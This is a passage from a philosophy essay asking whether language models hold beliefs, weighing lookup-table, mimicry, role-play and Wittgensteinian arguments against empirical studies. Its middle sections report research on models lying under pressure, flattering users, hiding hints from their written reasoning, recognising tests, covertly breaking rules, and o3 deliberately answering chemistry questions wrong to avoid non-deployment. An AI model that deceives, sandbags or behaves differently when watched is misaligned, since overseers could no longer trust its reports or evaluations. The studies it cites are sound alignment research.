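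No system that anyone can build works this way, including language models. Even a network with a trillion weights could store only a minute part of the table, so nearly every long conversation is new to it, and it has to produce its replies from resources it reuses across conversations. The table therefore does little to weaken behaviour as evidence. An observer who sees an agent answer unexpected questions about the museum, change its bookings and respond to a new notice can dismiss the hypothesis that someone wrote out every reply in advance. Shieber argues in another article that a test can show whether a system meets the further conditions that critics want to place on intelligence, if we accept statistical rather than logical proof.

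Block suggests a hybrid machine that is harder to dismiss than the table. It combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA. A language model may similarly have memorised some passages and handle others by shallow habits. But memorising the museum's hours doesn't prevent an agent from believing them, since that is how most people come to know them. Memorisation counts against belief only when the memorised sentence affects nothing except whether the agent repeats it.

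The size of the table does not answer the objection of principle. Block replies that behaviourists offered their view as an analysis of what intelligence is, so one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Someone who says that a square is any figure with four equal sides is wrong even if nobody ever draws a rhombus. McDermott reports a suggestion by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that a program should also have to be of reasonable size, so that it must compress information about the world. This requirement seems sensible and excludes the table, but it restricts how the machine produces its behaviour, so anyone who accepts it has conceded that behaviour alone is not enough. Block makes the same point about a proposal to exclude machines whose searches grow exponentially.

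The behaviourist would do better to deny that the table lacks intelligence, and McDermott gives a reason to. Suppose researchers write a program that models a human mind well enough for us to say it has beliefs. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating some results in advance and storing them. Doing this automatically for every possible conversation would turn the program into Block's table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that we should credit the faster version with whatever mental states we credited to the original. He thinks the table seems stupid to us because we focus on the simple device that searches it and forget the table itself.

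McDermott's argument is strongest if we think of the table as a tree. Once the user has shown the machine a notice about Monday opening, it is on a branch where all its later replies treat the museum as open. Its position in the tree therefore plays part of the role of a belief. But the same position also has to stand for everything else the machine supposedly believes. The replies about Monday tickets and the Monday café are separate entries, and a misprint in one would not affect the other. In a person, or in any machine small enough to build, we expect one mistake about opening hours to affect many replies. It also seems possible that any thinking behind the table happened when the original program calculated the replies, and that the finished table only plays them back. It is therefore less obvious than Block suggests whether the table has beliefs, and whether he has refuted the constitutive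 claim. A strict dispositionalist can say that the table has beliefs, but must then accept that a big enough recording can have them.

The criterial claim is easier to defend. Block considers the objection that we normally treat what a system can do as "criterial for intelligence", and that he is changing the meaning of the word. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is in fact copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. When we discover this, we withdraw our praise without changing what we mean by "intelligent". A defender of defeasible criteria should agree. Brilliant play is a good reason to call someone clever, and finding out that he copied the moves defeats it. Discovering a tape inside the museum agent could defeat the attribution of belief in the same way, but until then the agent's conduct would remain a good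 reason for attributing belief to it.

Block allows that things built differently from us can think. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on different principles. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument requires only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not count as intelligent. A language model therefore does not belong in the same class as the table merely because it works differently from a brain.

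### Whether the objections assume a hidden fact

Wittgensteinians reply that arguments of this kind seem to assume that a belief is a hidden item, for which behaviour can only ever be indirect evidence. If we give up that picture, they say, there is no further fact about what is believed that behaviour could leave unsettled.

The reply has some force in the case of *p* and *L*. An observer could only guess at the agent's confidence from the fees, but the agent with *p* = 0.9 and the agent with *p* = 0.225 differ in what they will pay for a voucher, and an observer can check that. If two combinations of belief and desire led to the same choice in every possible situation, and to the same statements about the agent's reasons, it would be hard to explain how they differed.

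The reply also applies to the problem about rules, though Kripke's sceptic would accept much of it. He too denies that a hidden mental act of meaning fixes how someone must continue the series. Kripke concludes that there is no fact about what the individual meant. Other readers of Wittgenstein say there is an ordinary fact, namely that the pupil was taught to add 2 and wrote the wrong number. They think this fact seemed inadequate only because we wanted something further to underlie it.

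The reply is weaker against Putnam, because the pain in his story is concealed but not private in the sense that Wittgenstein attacked. Putnam considers the objection that nobody could test whether the super-super-spartans feel pain, and answers that we could examine their brains. Finding a pattern that merely accompanies pain in ordinary people would not be enough, since the super-super-spartans might be different. But suppose that scientists detected waves from human brains, found a simple way of decoding them into a person's unspoken thoughts in English, and got equally coherent English from the super-super-spartans. It would be unreasonable to attribute this to chance. Putnam allows that later evidence could overturn the conclusion, for instance if other waves decoded into boasts about having fooled us.

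The lookup table's tape isn't private, and neither are a network's activations. A Wittgensteinian may still say that the tape is irrelevant to whether the machine believes anything, but not on the grounds that nobody could check it. He would have to show that we use "believes" without regard to how behaviour is produced, and the case of Jones suggests that we often do consider this when we use such words.

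## Imitation, pretence and role play

Jones lost his reputation as a chess genius when people learned that he was copying the grandmasters' moves. A similar suspicion applies to language models, because they learned to write from text by people who mostly believed what they wrote. If the museum agent writes "the museum is closed on Mondays" only because people write such things, its message may be as poor a sign of belief as Jones's moves were of skill.

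People sometimes express this suspicion by saying that a model only pretends to believe things. Wittgenstein gives us reason to be careful with that word. In §249 of the *Investigations* he asks whether we are too hasty in assuming that a baby's smile is not pretence, and what experience we base the assumption on. He adds that lying is a language-game to be learned like any other. In §250 he asks why a dog can't simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. We might train a dog to howl when nothing hurts, but "the right surroundings for this behaviour to be real simulation would still be missing".

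Wittgenstein doesn't list the surroundings that pretence requires, but an ordinary case suggests some. A man who fakes a bad back to get off work wants his employer to believe something false. He knows how people with bad backs move, and he straightens up once his employer can't see him. None of this is true of a dog trained to howl for a biscuit. In the *Philosophy of Psychology* fragment, Wittgenstein says that a dog can't be a hypocrite, but it can't be sincere either. He also says that a dog believes its master is at the door, so a creature can have beliefs without being capable of sincerity or pretence.

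A network that has only been pretrained and is continuing an old guidebook seems to lack the surroundings that pretence requires. It isn't trying to convince anyone, and it has no unobserved moments in which to drop the act. An AI agent that tells a user a museum is closed has more of these surroundings, since it has a goal, a user who relies on its word, and often written reasoning that the user never sees. But pretenders normally have beliefs about the facts and about their audience, so anyone who says the agent is pretending to believe the museum is closed seems to credit it with beliefs of that kind. A sceptic about machine belief therefore needs a notion of imitation that doesn't presuppose a mind.

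### The mimicry argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that we should presume that aliens who pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate are conscious, since otherwise we would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious ourselves. They argue that this presumption does not hold for mimics, however well they perform.

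Their account of mimicry comes from biology. Birds avoid monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and the viceroy butterfly has evolved similar wings. Birds treat the monarch's wing pattern (S1) as a sign of toxicity (F). The viceroy is a mimic because the best explanation of its pattern (S2) is how birds react to the pattern's resemblance to S1, rather than any toxicity in the viceroy. A mimic may still have F. It also need not fool anyone; a parrot's owner, for example, doesn't mistake its speech for a person's.

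The argument then runs:

1. When something is a mimic, the fact that it has S2 is not normally enough for us to infer that it has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics, meaning that their apparent signs of consciousness are best explained as modelled on ours, for an audience that takes such signs in us to indicate consciousness.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from features that would indicate consciousness in a person.

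One of their examples concerns knowledge, which is close to belief. If ChatGPT says that the capital of California is Sacramento, we can't infer that it knows this, as we could if a person said it. They argue that a purely pretrained model would have answered differently if just the human texts had been different, but not if just the world had been different.

This conclusion removes a reason for saying that the system is conscious but gives no reason for saying that it isn't, so mimicry works as a defeater. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects to treating mimics differently from human beings at all. A perfect mimic would pass every test that interaction can provide, so anyone who treats it differently must be relying on metaphysical commitments. On this view, someone who suspends judgement about the mimic should also suspend judgement about other people.

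Schwitzgebel and Pober have a good answer to this. Developers trained the system on human text for human readers, and ordinary historical facts like this affect what best explains its behaviour. A hiker who sees a rattlesnake on the path should normally believe it is real, but she has reason to hesitate if she has just passed a shop selling rubber ones. We have no comparable reason to suspect that other people were built to resemble believers.

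### The gaming problem

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a related difficulty about sentience, the capacity to have feelings, in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Their reasoning, in a passage that York University's news site YFile (2023) reproduces, goes roughly as follows:

1. In everyday conversation, people have criteria for accepting a description of feelings as believable.
2. A language model's training data implicitly contain those criteria.
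3. Its design leads it to produce text as close as possible to what a human might say.
4. So we should expect its descriptions of feelings to meet our criteria whether or not it has any.
5. So the fact that they do is not good evidence that it has feelings.

They call this gaming, but they don't assume that the model intends to deceive anyone, or intends anything at all. In a further extract, published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023), Andrews and Birch discuss systems that do have objectives. They argue that a system that isn't sentient could still have the goal of convincing users that it is, because this could serve many of its objectives. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts models with mice. When a mouse behaves as if it has feelings, a researcher need not worry that it knows everything humans find persuasive.

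Probabilities make the effect clear. Let *B* be some behaviour and *F* the state it is supposed to indicate. How much *B* supports *F* depends on the ratio

P(*B* | *F*) / P(*B* | not-*F*).

Suppose that people complain of toothache 90% of the time when they have it and 3% of the time when they don't. A complaint is then 30 times as likely from someone with toothache as from someone without it, so if we thought a person had a 10% chance of toothache, their complaint should raise our estimate to about 77%. If a system would produce the complaint 90% of the time either way, the complaint should not change our estimate.

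### What carries over to belief

The first premise of the mimicry argument is about mimics in general, so it applies to belief too. The argument also claims that the system would behave the same way whether or not it had the state in question. This is doubtful for beliefs, though it may be true of a chatbot's reports of pain. A belief about opening hours should change when the agent gets new information, and an experimenter can supply that information without changing the training text. An agent that only repeats old guidebooks will ignore a notice of new opening hours, while one that takes in the notice will change its advice and bookings, so the likelihood ratio is far from 1.

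Schwitzgebel and Pober could reply that models also learned from text how people react to notices, so the agent may be imitating someone who has read one. How much this matters depends on what belief is. If belief is largely a pattern of dispositions, an agent that reproduces the pattern, including the bookings and the corrections, has the belief, just as a man who imitates a swimmer well enough to cross a river has swum across it. On a deep theory, in which beliefs are inner states of a certain kind, the agent may not have the belief. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that mimicry can produce the feature being mimicked if the audience is demanding enough, since the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They doubt that today's audiences are that demanding. This is plausible for greetings and expressions of friendship, but less so for travel plans, because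 a traveller sent to a closed museum will notice the mistake.

The argument about Sacramento is weaker than it looks. A pupil in Wales who learned the capital of California from a book would also have answered differently if every book had named another city, and we don't conclude from this that she has no belief. Schwitzgebel and Pober can point to a difference in aim, because pretraining rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's reply that posttraining can favour internal states that help produce factually accurate answers, and so give those states the function of tracking the world. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such training makes models less than pure mimics, but they still think patterns from pretraining mainly explain why the models' words resemble ours.

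Models sometimes repeat a familiar answer even when the question has changed. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe models that kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died, or so that the surgeon was explicitly male. This is a good reason to deny that those models believed what they said about that surgeon, but it gives us little reason to deny that they believed anything, because people also answer familiar questions too quickly.

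The gaming problem therefore affects some criteria for belief more than others. A model can easily learn to write "I'm quite sure" or "That's odd, I thought it was closed" from people who were sure or surprised, so these phrases are weak evidence of belief. It is harder for a model to learn from the training text to bet well, or to change its plan sensibly after unexpected news, without keeping track of the facts.

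Defenders of machine belief often point out that children learn to speak by imitation too. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that children imitate, but deny that they are mainly mimics. If a parent says "blicket" in front of a blicket and the child repeats it, Schwitzgebel and Pober hold that the child says the word because the child understands that it refers to the object. They say something similar about Alex, a parrot who said "four corner paper" when he saw square pieces of paper. Alex relied on a parrot's ability to mimic, but his words worked as signals about the paper.

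The reply is right that a speaker who learned by imitation can still mean and believe things, provided that something other than resemblance now explains the words. But the comparison with children doesn't show that any language model meets this condition. Before they can talk, children reach for things they want and look for toys that have rolled out of sight, so we have some evidence of what they believe apart from the words they copy. A language model has no such earlier stage, so the evidence has to come from what it does now.

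### Playing a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. We can then apply ordinary words such as "believes" to the character without applying them literally to the network. They compare the network to a simulator that can produce many characters, and warn against looking for the network's authentic voice behind them.

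They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of something, answer every question consistently, and then name a mouse. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same answers. It had not settled on an object, although the character it was playing said that it had. This rules out one particular attribution, that the chatbot was thinking of a mouse. The argument would not apply to a model that had written "mouse" in its hidden reasoning at the beginning and consulted that note throughout.

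Shanahan and his co-authors also use repeated generation to distinguish kinds of false statement. Suppose the museum is open on Mondays, and we generate the agent's reply twenty times. If some replies say it closes on Monday, others say Tuesday and the rest name no closing day, the agent was making the answer up, and we should not say it believed any of them. If every reply says Monday because the agent's information is out of date, its mistake resembles a person's honest mistake. If it says Monday only when a rival attraction has written its instructions, it is behaving like a liar, and we should look at what it does without those instructions.

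The account does not easily explain who holds the belief. Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer, but no actor or audience member needs to believe it. If the travel assistant were a character only in that sense, nobody would believe that the museum is closed. Yet the agent has bought real tickets for Sunday. J. L. Austin's *Pretending* (1958) describes a man who pretends to clean windows so that he can note the valuables inside. The man really is cleaning the windows. Similarly, an agent that plays a travel assistant by checking opening hours and buying real tickets is doing a travel assistant's work, whatever else is true of it.

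Another difficulty is that one role can contain another. The user might ask the assistant for a short story in which a guide tells visitors that the museum is open every day. The guide's words give us no reason to say that the assistant believes this, and it should still book Sunday. Here it makes sense to attribute the belief to whichever role governs the bookings. This fits the view that the running conversation is the believer, because it contains both the story and the purchase. If we attributed the belief to the network instead, we would have to say that it also believes whatever its characters say in other conversations.

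In a later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan imagines a community that has lived with AI agents in a virtual world and come to treat them as conscious. His approach, which owes much to Wittgenstein, implies that nothing more needs to be said. From the standpoint of role play, though, the agents are mere imitations, and Shanahan asks what difference could be greater than that between conscious behaviour and its imitation. Wittgenstein asked almost the same question about pain. Shanahan suggests that researchers might discover mechanisms equivalent to ours behind the imitation, or that the community might develop a new way of talking about such agents.

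The contrast between pretending and the real thing is less stark for belief than for pain. We know what is missing when an actor groans without being in pain. When an actor plays a believer, such as the travel agent in the training film, the difference shows in what he does after the performance. If the performance never ended, and he always planned around Monday closing, corrected other people about it and changed his mind when he saw a new notice, it would be hard to say what he lacked. We therefore need to know how a model behaves when its role or instructions change.

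### What models say under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Richard Ren, Arunim Agarwal, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked a model about a fact in several neutral ways and treated consistent answers as its belief. They then asked about the same fact in a situation that gave the model a reason to say something false, such as acting as a publicist for a client with something to hide. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer was true. This separates lying from ignorance, which many tests of truthfulness fail to do.

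Grok 2 lied the most of the thirty models the researchers tested, in 63% of cases, and every model was honest in fewer than half. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest. These results are a reason to distrust what a model says while it acts as a publicist, but they are not evidence that it lacks beliefs, because the researchers could identify a lie only where the model's neutral answers agreed with each other. Where those answers conflicted, the test found no belief for the model to contradict, and these cases support scepticism about model beliefs better than the lies do.

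One objection is that the neutral answers also come from a role, that of the helpful assistant. The test then compares two performances, and it isn't obvious why the assistant's should count as what the model believes. One reason to prefer the assistant's answer is that it stays the same when the wording and purpose of the question change, while the publicist's claim depends on having that client. This reason would be stronger if the model also relied on the neutral answer when it had to act.

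### Giving way to the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, studies flattery by AI models. In one experiment, a model answered a factual question, and the user said she doubted the answer and asked if the model was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. The paper also reports that the people who rate replies sometimes prefer a convincing reply that agrees with the user to a correct one, which helps explain why models flatter users.

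A change of answer isn't always a fault. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues challenged the answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, moving to the right answer in about 44% and to a wrong one in about 15%. The changes to a wrong answer matter more for belief, because a model that reversed itself whenever anyone objected would also have corrected many of its mistakes.

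A model that gives way when a user objects may have changed its mind too easily, said what the user wanted to hear, or had no view in the first place. People do the first two too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. An agent's bookings can serve the same purpose as those private answers. If the museum agent says "You're right, it's open on Mondays" but keeps the Sunday tickets, its concession looks like politeness. If it buys Monday tickets after one unsupported objection, and would have done the same for any other day, we have little reason to say it thought the museum was closed on Mondays.

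### Words and deeds

Sometimes a model's actions differ from its words even without pressure from a user. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied, Jörg Bornschein and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B choose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. A good strategy must try neglected options as well as repeat successful ones, so the researchers asked the model to use a standard formula to work out the best choice before acting. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When the reasoning was correct, the model still chose the option it had worked out in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it chose the one that had given the best rewards so far.

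If the model's recommendation affects nothing else it says or does, we have no good reason to say that it believed the recommended option was better when it chose another. A smoker who believes that she should stop also acts against her belief, but she usually shows it in other ways, such as hiding her cigarettes from her children. A gap between words and deeds on one kind of task defeats attributions of belief that rest on the words in that task. It would count against belief in general only if it appeared almost everywhere, so that what a model said hardly ever helped us to predict what it did. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this isn't so for highly capable models.

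A model's account of its reasons can be unreliable even when its answer fits them. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. This undermines claims about why a model believes something more than claims about what it believes, since a traveller can be wrong about where she read the opening hours and still believe them.

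Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a model's answers are sensitive to wording is more serious. If this sensitivity were widespread, it could count against attributing any belief to the model, because a disposition that disappears when someone rewords the question is hardly a disposition to treat something as true.

### When the model recognises a test

These experiments assume that models behave in tests roughly as they would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins, Govind Pimpale and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

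Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models to reason about rules against covert action, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found evidence that recognising a test made covert action less likely, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

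In one of the tests, o3 read a document saying that a model might not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry. It reasoned that it should get some questions wrong deliberately, and did. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in his imitation game. o3's mistakes are a reason not to attribute to it the beliefs that its wrong answers express, but also a reason to attribute others, since a model can't reliably choose wrong answers on purpose unless it can tell which answers are right. o3 had many more of the surroundings for pretence than Wittgenstein's dog: it had a purpose in misleading the testers, reasoned about how to do it, and behaved differently when it lacked that purpose.

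Tests of belief are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. This recognition doesn't show that the model lacks beliefs, and taking itself to be in a test is a plausible candidate for a belief. Suppose that researchers build a website for an invented museum, post a notice saying that it opens on Mondays, and watch an agent change its booking. An agent that took the museum to be invented could accept the notice for the sake of the exercise without believing that any such museum opens on Mondays, much as a person does when working through a textbook problem. A better test would use a real museum whose hours have recently changed and a real visitor who needs the tickets.

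## Forms of life: whether belief needs a living participant

Some readers of Wittgenstein would deny that an agent believed anything even if it passed the test with a real museum and a real visitor. They hold that believing belongs to the life people lead together, and that a program has no share in that life even if it books tickets well. They sometimes sum this up as "belief is a form of life" and credit the phrase to Wittgenstein, but he never says this in the *Investigations*.

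### Where the phrase occurs

Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, counts only three uses of the phrase in the *Investigations*. In §19 Wittgenstein imagines a language made up only of orders and reports in battle, and adds that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. In §23 he uses the word "language-game" to stress that speaking is part of an activity, or a form of life. In §241 an opponent asks whether human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, which is agreement "not in opinions, but rather in form of life".

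All three remarks are about language. Hacker explains the third with the example of measuring. People may agree that a certain ruler is one metre long, but this agreement is useless unless they also lay the ruler alongside things and read off the length in the same way. They must mostly get the same results too. If no two people ever got the same length for the same object, the practice of measuring would soon disappear.

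Wittgenstein comes closer to connecting the phrase "form of life" with attitudes such as belief in three other places. In the *Philosophy of Psychology* fragment, he says that the manifestations of hope are "modifications of this complicated form of life", meaning the life of those who have mastered a language. In §358 of *On Certainty*, notes from his last years, he says he would like to regard one kind of certainty as a form of life, that of someone who says "I know that's a chair" and would be bewildered if it turned out not to be one. He immediately calls this "very badly expressed and probably badly thought as well". In §359 he tries again, describing this certainty as beyond being justified or unjustified, "as it were, as something animal". Hacker agrees that the second version is much better and that the phrase "form of life" only obscured the point.

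The third place is the 1938 lectures on religious belief, where Wittgenstein asks why one form of life shouldn't culminate in an utterance of belief in a Last Judgement. Here the form of life is the believer's whole way of living, and the belief is something he comes to express within it. Wittgenstein says that if someone tells him there is a German aeroplane overhead and he answers that he isn't so sure, the two speakers are fairly near each other. But if someone says he believes in a Last Judgement and Wittgenstein gives the same answer, there is an enormous gulf between them. Wittgenstein would not say that he believed the opposite, although he understands the words.

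The comparison suggests that how much people must share depends on what is believed. A person who has never lived as a religious believer may be unable to agree or disagree with one about the Last Judgement, but travellers from very different cultures can disagree about whether a door is locked and try the handle to find out. "The museum is closed on Mondays" is much more like the remark about the aeroplane. Anyone who says that an agent can't believe it because the agent doesn't share our lives must show why a belief about opening hours requires a shared life, and can't rely on the religious example alone.

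### The dog and the day after tomorrow

The passage on hope is the most useful of the three, because in it Wittgenstein also discusses a believer that has no language. He says that we can imagine an animal angry, fearful, sad, joyful or startled, and asks why we can't imagine it hopeful. He then says that a dog believes its master is at the door, and asks what the dog can't do if it can't also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow. He leaves the question unanswered. In §650 of the *Investigations* he makes the same contrast with fear. We say that a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow.

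A natural answer is that nothing the dog does on Monday could show that it expects its master on Wednesday, rather than on Tuesday or just soon. When it hears steps and runs to the door, it shows that it takes its master to be there now. If he came home every other evening, the dog might learn to wait on the right evenings, but each time it would show only that it expected him that evening. A person can show on Monday that they expect someone on Wednesday, by saying so or by crossing the days off a calendar.

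Some beliefs about tomorrow may not require language. In an experiment that Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published in 2007, western scrub-jays spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in one where they got none. When the birds unexpectedly got the chance to store pine nuts one evening, they put more in the compartment without breakfast. They may have been providing for the next morning, though a sceptic could say they had only learned to associate that compartment with hunger. Language, or something with the same function, seems indispensable only where a belief's content depends on counting or dates. "Closed on Mondays" is an example, since a creature with no calendar could hardly tell Mondays from the other days of the week.

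Hacker gives a stricter reason for saying that only language users can hope. He considers a dog that looks up and wags its tail as its master goes to the fridge, and asks why this isn't a primitive kind of hope. He answers that we can't hope for what we know to be impossible, such as meeting Julius Caesar tomorrow, or for what is inevitable, such as Wednesday following Tuesday. He argues that one must grasp these limits to hope, and that this takes mastery of the word "hope". But the limits may restrict what we can sensibly say a dog hopes for even if the dog doesn't grasp them. Belief has limits too, since we couldn't make sense of someone who claimed to believe that it was both raining and not raining. If every believer had to understand such limits, the dog could not believe that its master was at the door.

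The museum agent's abilities are roughly the opposite of the dog's. It can write "the day after tomorrow", tell Monday from Tuesday and buy a ticket for a date next month, but it cannot prick up its ears or run to the door. If a creature can hold only beliefs it has some way of showing, the agent could well have beliefs about opening hours, but it is less clear what would show that it believed its master was at the door.

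Many philosophers have thought that a system with language but no body would lack something more basic. Daniel Dennett, in an early book quoted in Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, imagined giving a computer a description of the Taj Mahal. It might reply that the building must be very beautiful, but we would also want it to say things like "Take me there; I want to see for myself". Dennett thought such a reply would be a hoax if the computer had no senses. He later called programs that perceive and act only through language "bedridden", and denied that they could achieve real understanding. Alan Turing had suggested in the 1940s that the surest way to build a thinking machine would be to give it cameras, microphones and wheels, and let it roam the countryside.

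Dennett's example is persuasive for beauty, because when someone calls a building beautiful, we partly want them to be interested in looking at it. It is less persuasive for opening hours. Someone blind from birth can believe that the Taj Mahal is white and that it closes on Fridays, and she is as good an authority as anyone on the closing day. Her case shows that a believer need not have had the particular experience that the belief is about. It doesn't show that a body is unnecessary, because she has other senses and has found buildings closed before.

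Someone who thinks belief requires a body could reply that our more sophisticated beliefs grow out of simpler ones. In notes on cause and effect that Hacker quotes, Wittgenstein says that our language grows on a foundation of "steady" forms of life, or regular ways of acting. He adds that the primitive form of the language-game is certainty, because uncertainty could never lead to action. A child reaches for a cup long before she can wonder whether it is hers. On this view, an agent that can discuss Mondays but has never reached for anything has the later skill without the ways of acting that normally support it.

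This is a good description of how people come to have beliefs about Mondays. It would exclude the agent only if nothing else could support such beliefs. The agent has its own regular ways of acting, such as buying Sunday tickets without first asking whether Monday comes after Sunday. It is doubtful whether this amounts to what Wittgenstein called "something animal", but he was so dissatisfied with his remarks on the subject that they are a poor basis for a general rule about who can believe.

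### What Wittgenstein says about machines

Wittgenstein made few remarks about machines, and most of them concern pain or thinking. In the *Blue Book*, he compares thinking with toothache and later returns to machines. In a passage that Nyiri quotes, he says that the sentence "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. He sees this as the trouble, rather than our not yet knowing of a machine that could think.

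In §281 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, hears, is deaf, or is conscious or unconscious, a list that doesn't include belief. In §284 he asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and says we might as well ascribe them to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, he says, the difficulty vanishes and pain "seems able to get a foothold". He adds that a corpse, like the stone, seems inaccessible to pain.

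Wittgenstein turns to thinking in §§359–361. He asks whether the claim that a machine surely can't think is an empirical statement, and answers no. We say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks, though we also say it of dolls and perhaps of ghosts. He then imagines a chair thinking to itself. We want to know where it does this, whether in one of its parts or in the air around it, though we never ask this about a man. Wittgenstein says we ask because we don't yet know how the chair is supposed to be like a human being, for instance whether its head is at the top of its back.

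Wittgenstein is therefore treating the "cannot" in "a machine cannot think" as grammatical, meaning that it reflects how we use the word "think". His comparison in §248 of "Sensations are private" with "One plays patience by oneself" helps to explain this. If two people play, we call the game something else, so nobody had to watch players to establish that patience is a game for one. No invention could refute such a statement, but people could change what they call patience.

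Nyiri builds on this last possibility. In §360 Wittgenstein tells the reader to regard the word "think" as an instrument, and Nyiri points out that people can put instruments to new uses. He concludes that Wittgenstein's rule describes the practice of his time. Reading §360 as a prediction about what engineers can build is a mistake, and so is treating a clever machine as a refutation of it.

Even as a description of existing practice, the rule doesn't exclude the museum agent, because Wittgenstein doesn't specify which likeness to a human being counts. The agent lacks the likenesses that matter for pain, which are crying, wriggling and the look on a face. But it is a good deal like a human travel agent in the ways that matter for a belief about opening hours, since it plans around them, relies on them in conversation and responds to news about them. Anthony Kenny, whom Nyiri also quotes,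 would object. He complained of the "reckless application" of words for human beings to things insufficiently like them, including brains and electrical systems. His complaint is strongest when someone says that a brain decides or a circuit believes, since people decide and believe, not their parts. Kenny meant it to cover computers as well, but he would then have to say which missing likeness matters for belief.

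One candidate is being alive. The word "living" appears in §281, and in §454 Wittgenstein says that an arrow points only in the application that a living creature makes of it. An opponent of machine belief could likewise say that the agent's sentence is about the museum only because a user takes it that way. This fits the wording, but in §454 Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that pointing is a kind of hocus-pocus that only the mind can perform. He replaces the mental act with use, and doesn't argue that only organisms can use a sign. When the agent looks at "closed on Mondays" on a website and then buys Sunday tickets, the agent itself seems to have applied the sentence.

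### An attitude towards a soul

In the fragment, Wittgenstein considers someone who says of a friend, "I believe that he is suffering", and asks whether he also believes that his friend isn't an automaton. He thinks that saying he believes this, just like that, makes no sense. "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul," he writes. "I am not of the opinion that he has a soul." We pity other people and talk to them without first concluding that they have minds. In §420 he suggests telling yourself, while out in the street, that the children over there are mere automata. The words either become empty or produce an uncanny feeling.

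The same experiment gives a different result with the museum agent. A user can tell herself that its replies are mere automatism without the words becoming empty, because she knows roughly how developers built it. But doing so does not help her decide whether to go on Monday. The idea is uncanny with the children because it conflicts with the attitude she shows in everything else she does with them, such as comforting them when they fall. She does not need that attitude to ask the agent about tickets.

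The attitude towards a soul seems to matter more for pity than for attributing ordinary beliefs. A chess player may judge from the moves that an opponent he has never met thinks the bishop is safe, and he may go on saying so after learning that the opponent was a program. Nyiri notes that Dennett recommended taking the intentional stance when playing against strong chess computers. This shows at least that talk of what a system "thinks" can be useful without anyone comforting it. Affection for a chatbot does not show that it believes anything, since children also feel affection for dolls.

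### The argument from participation

The objection that the slogan was meant to express can be set out without the slogan:

1. The word "believes" has its use within a shared way of living.
2. Language models do not share that way of living.
3. So the word "believes" does not apply to language models.

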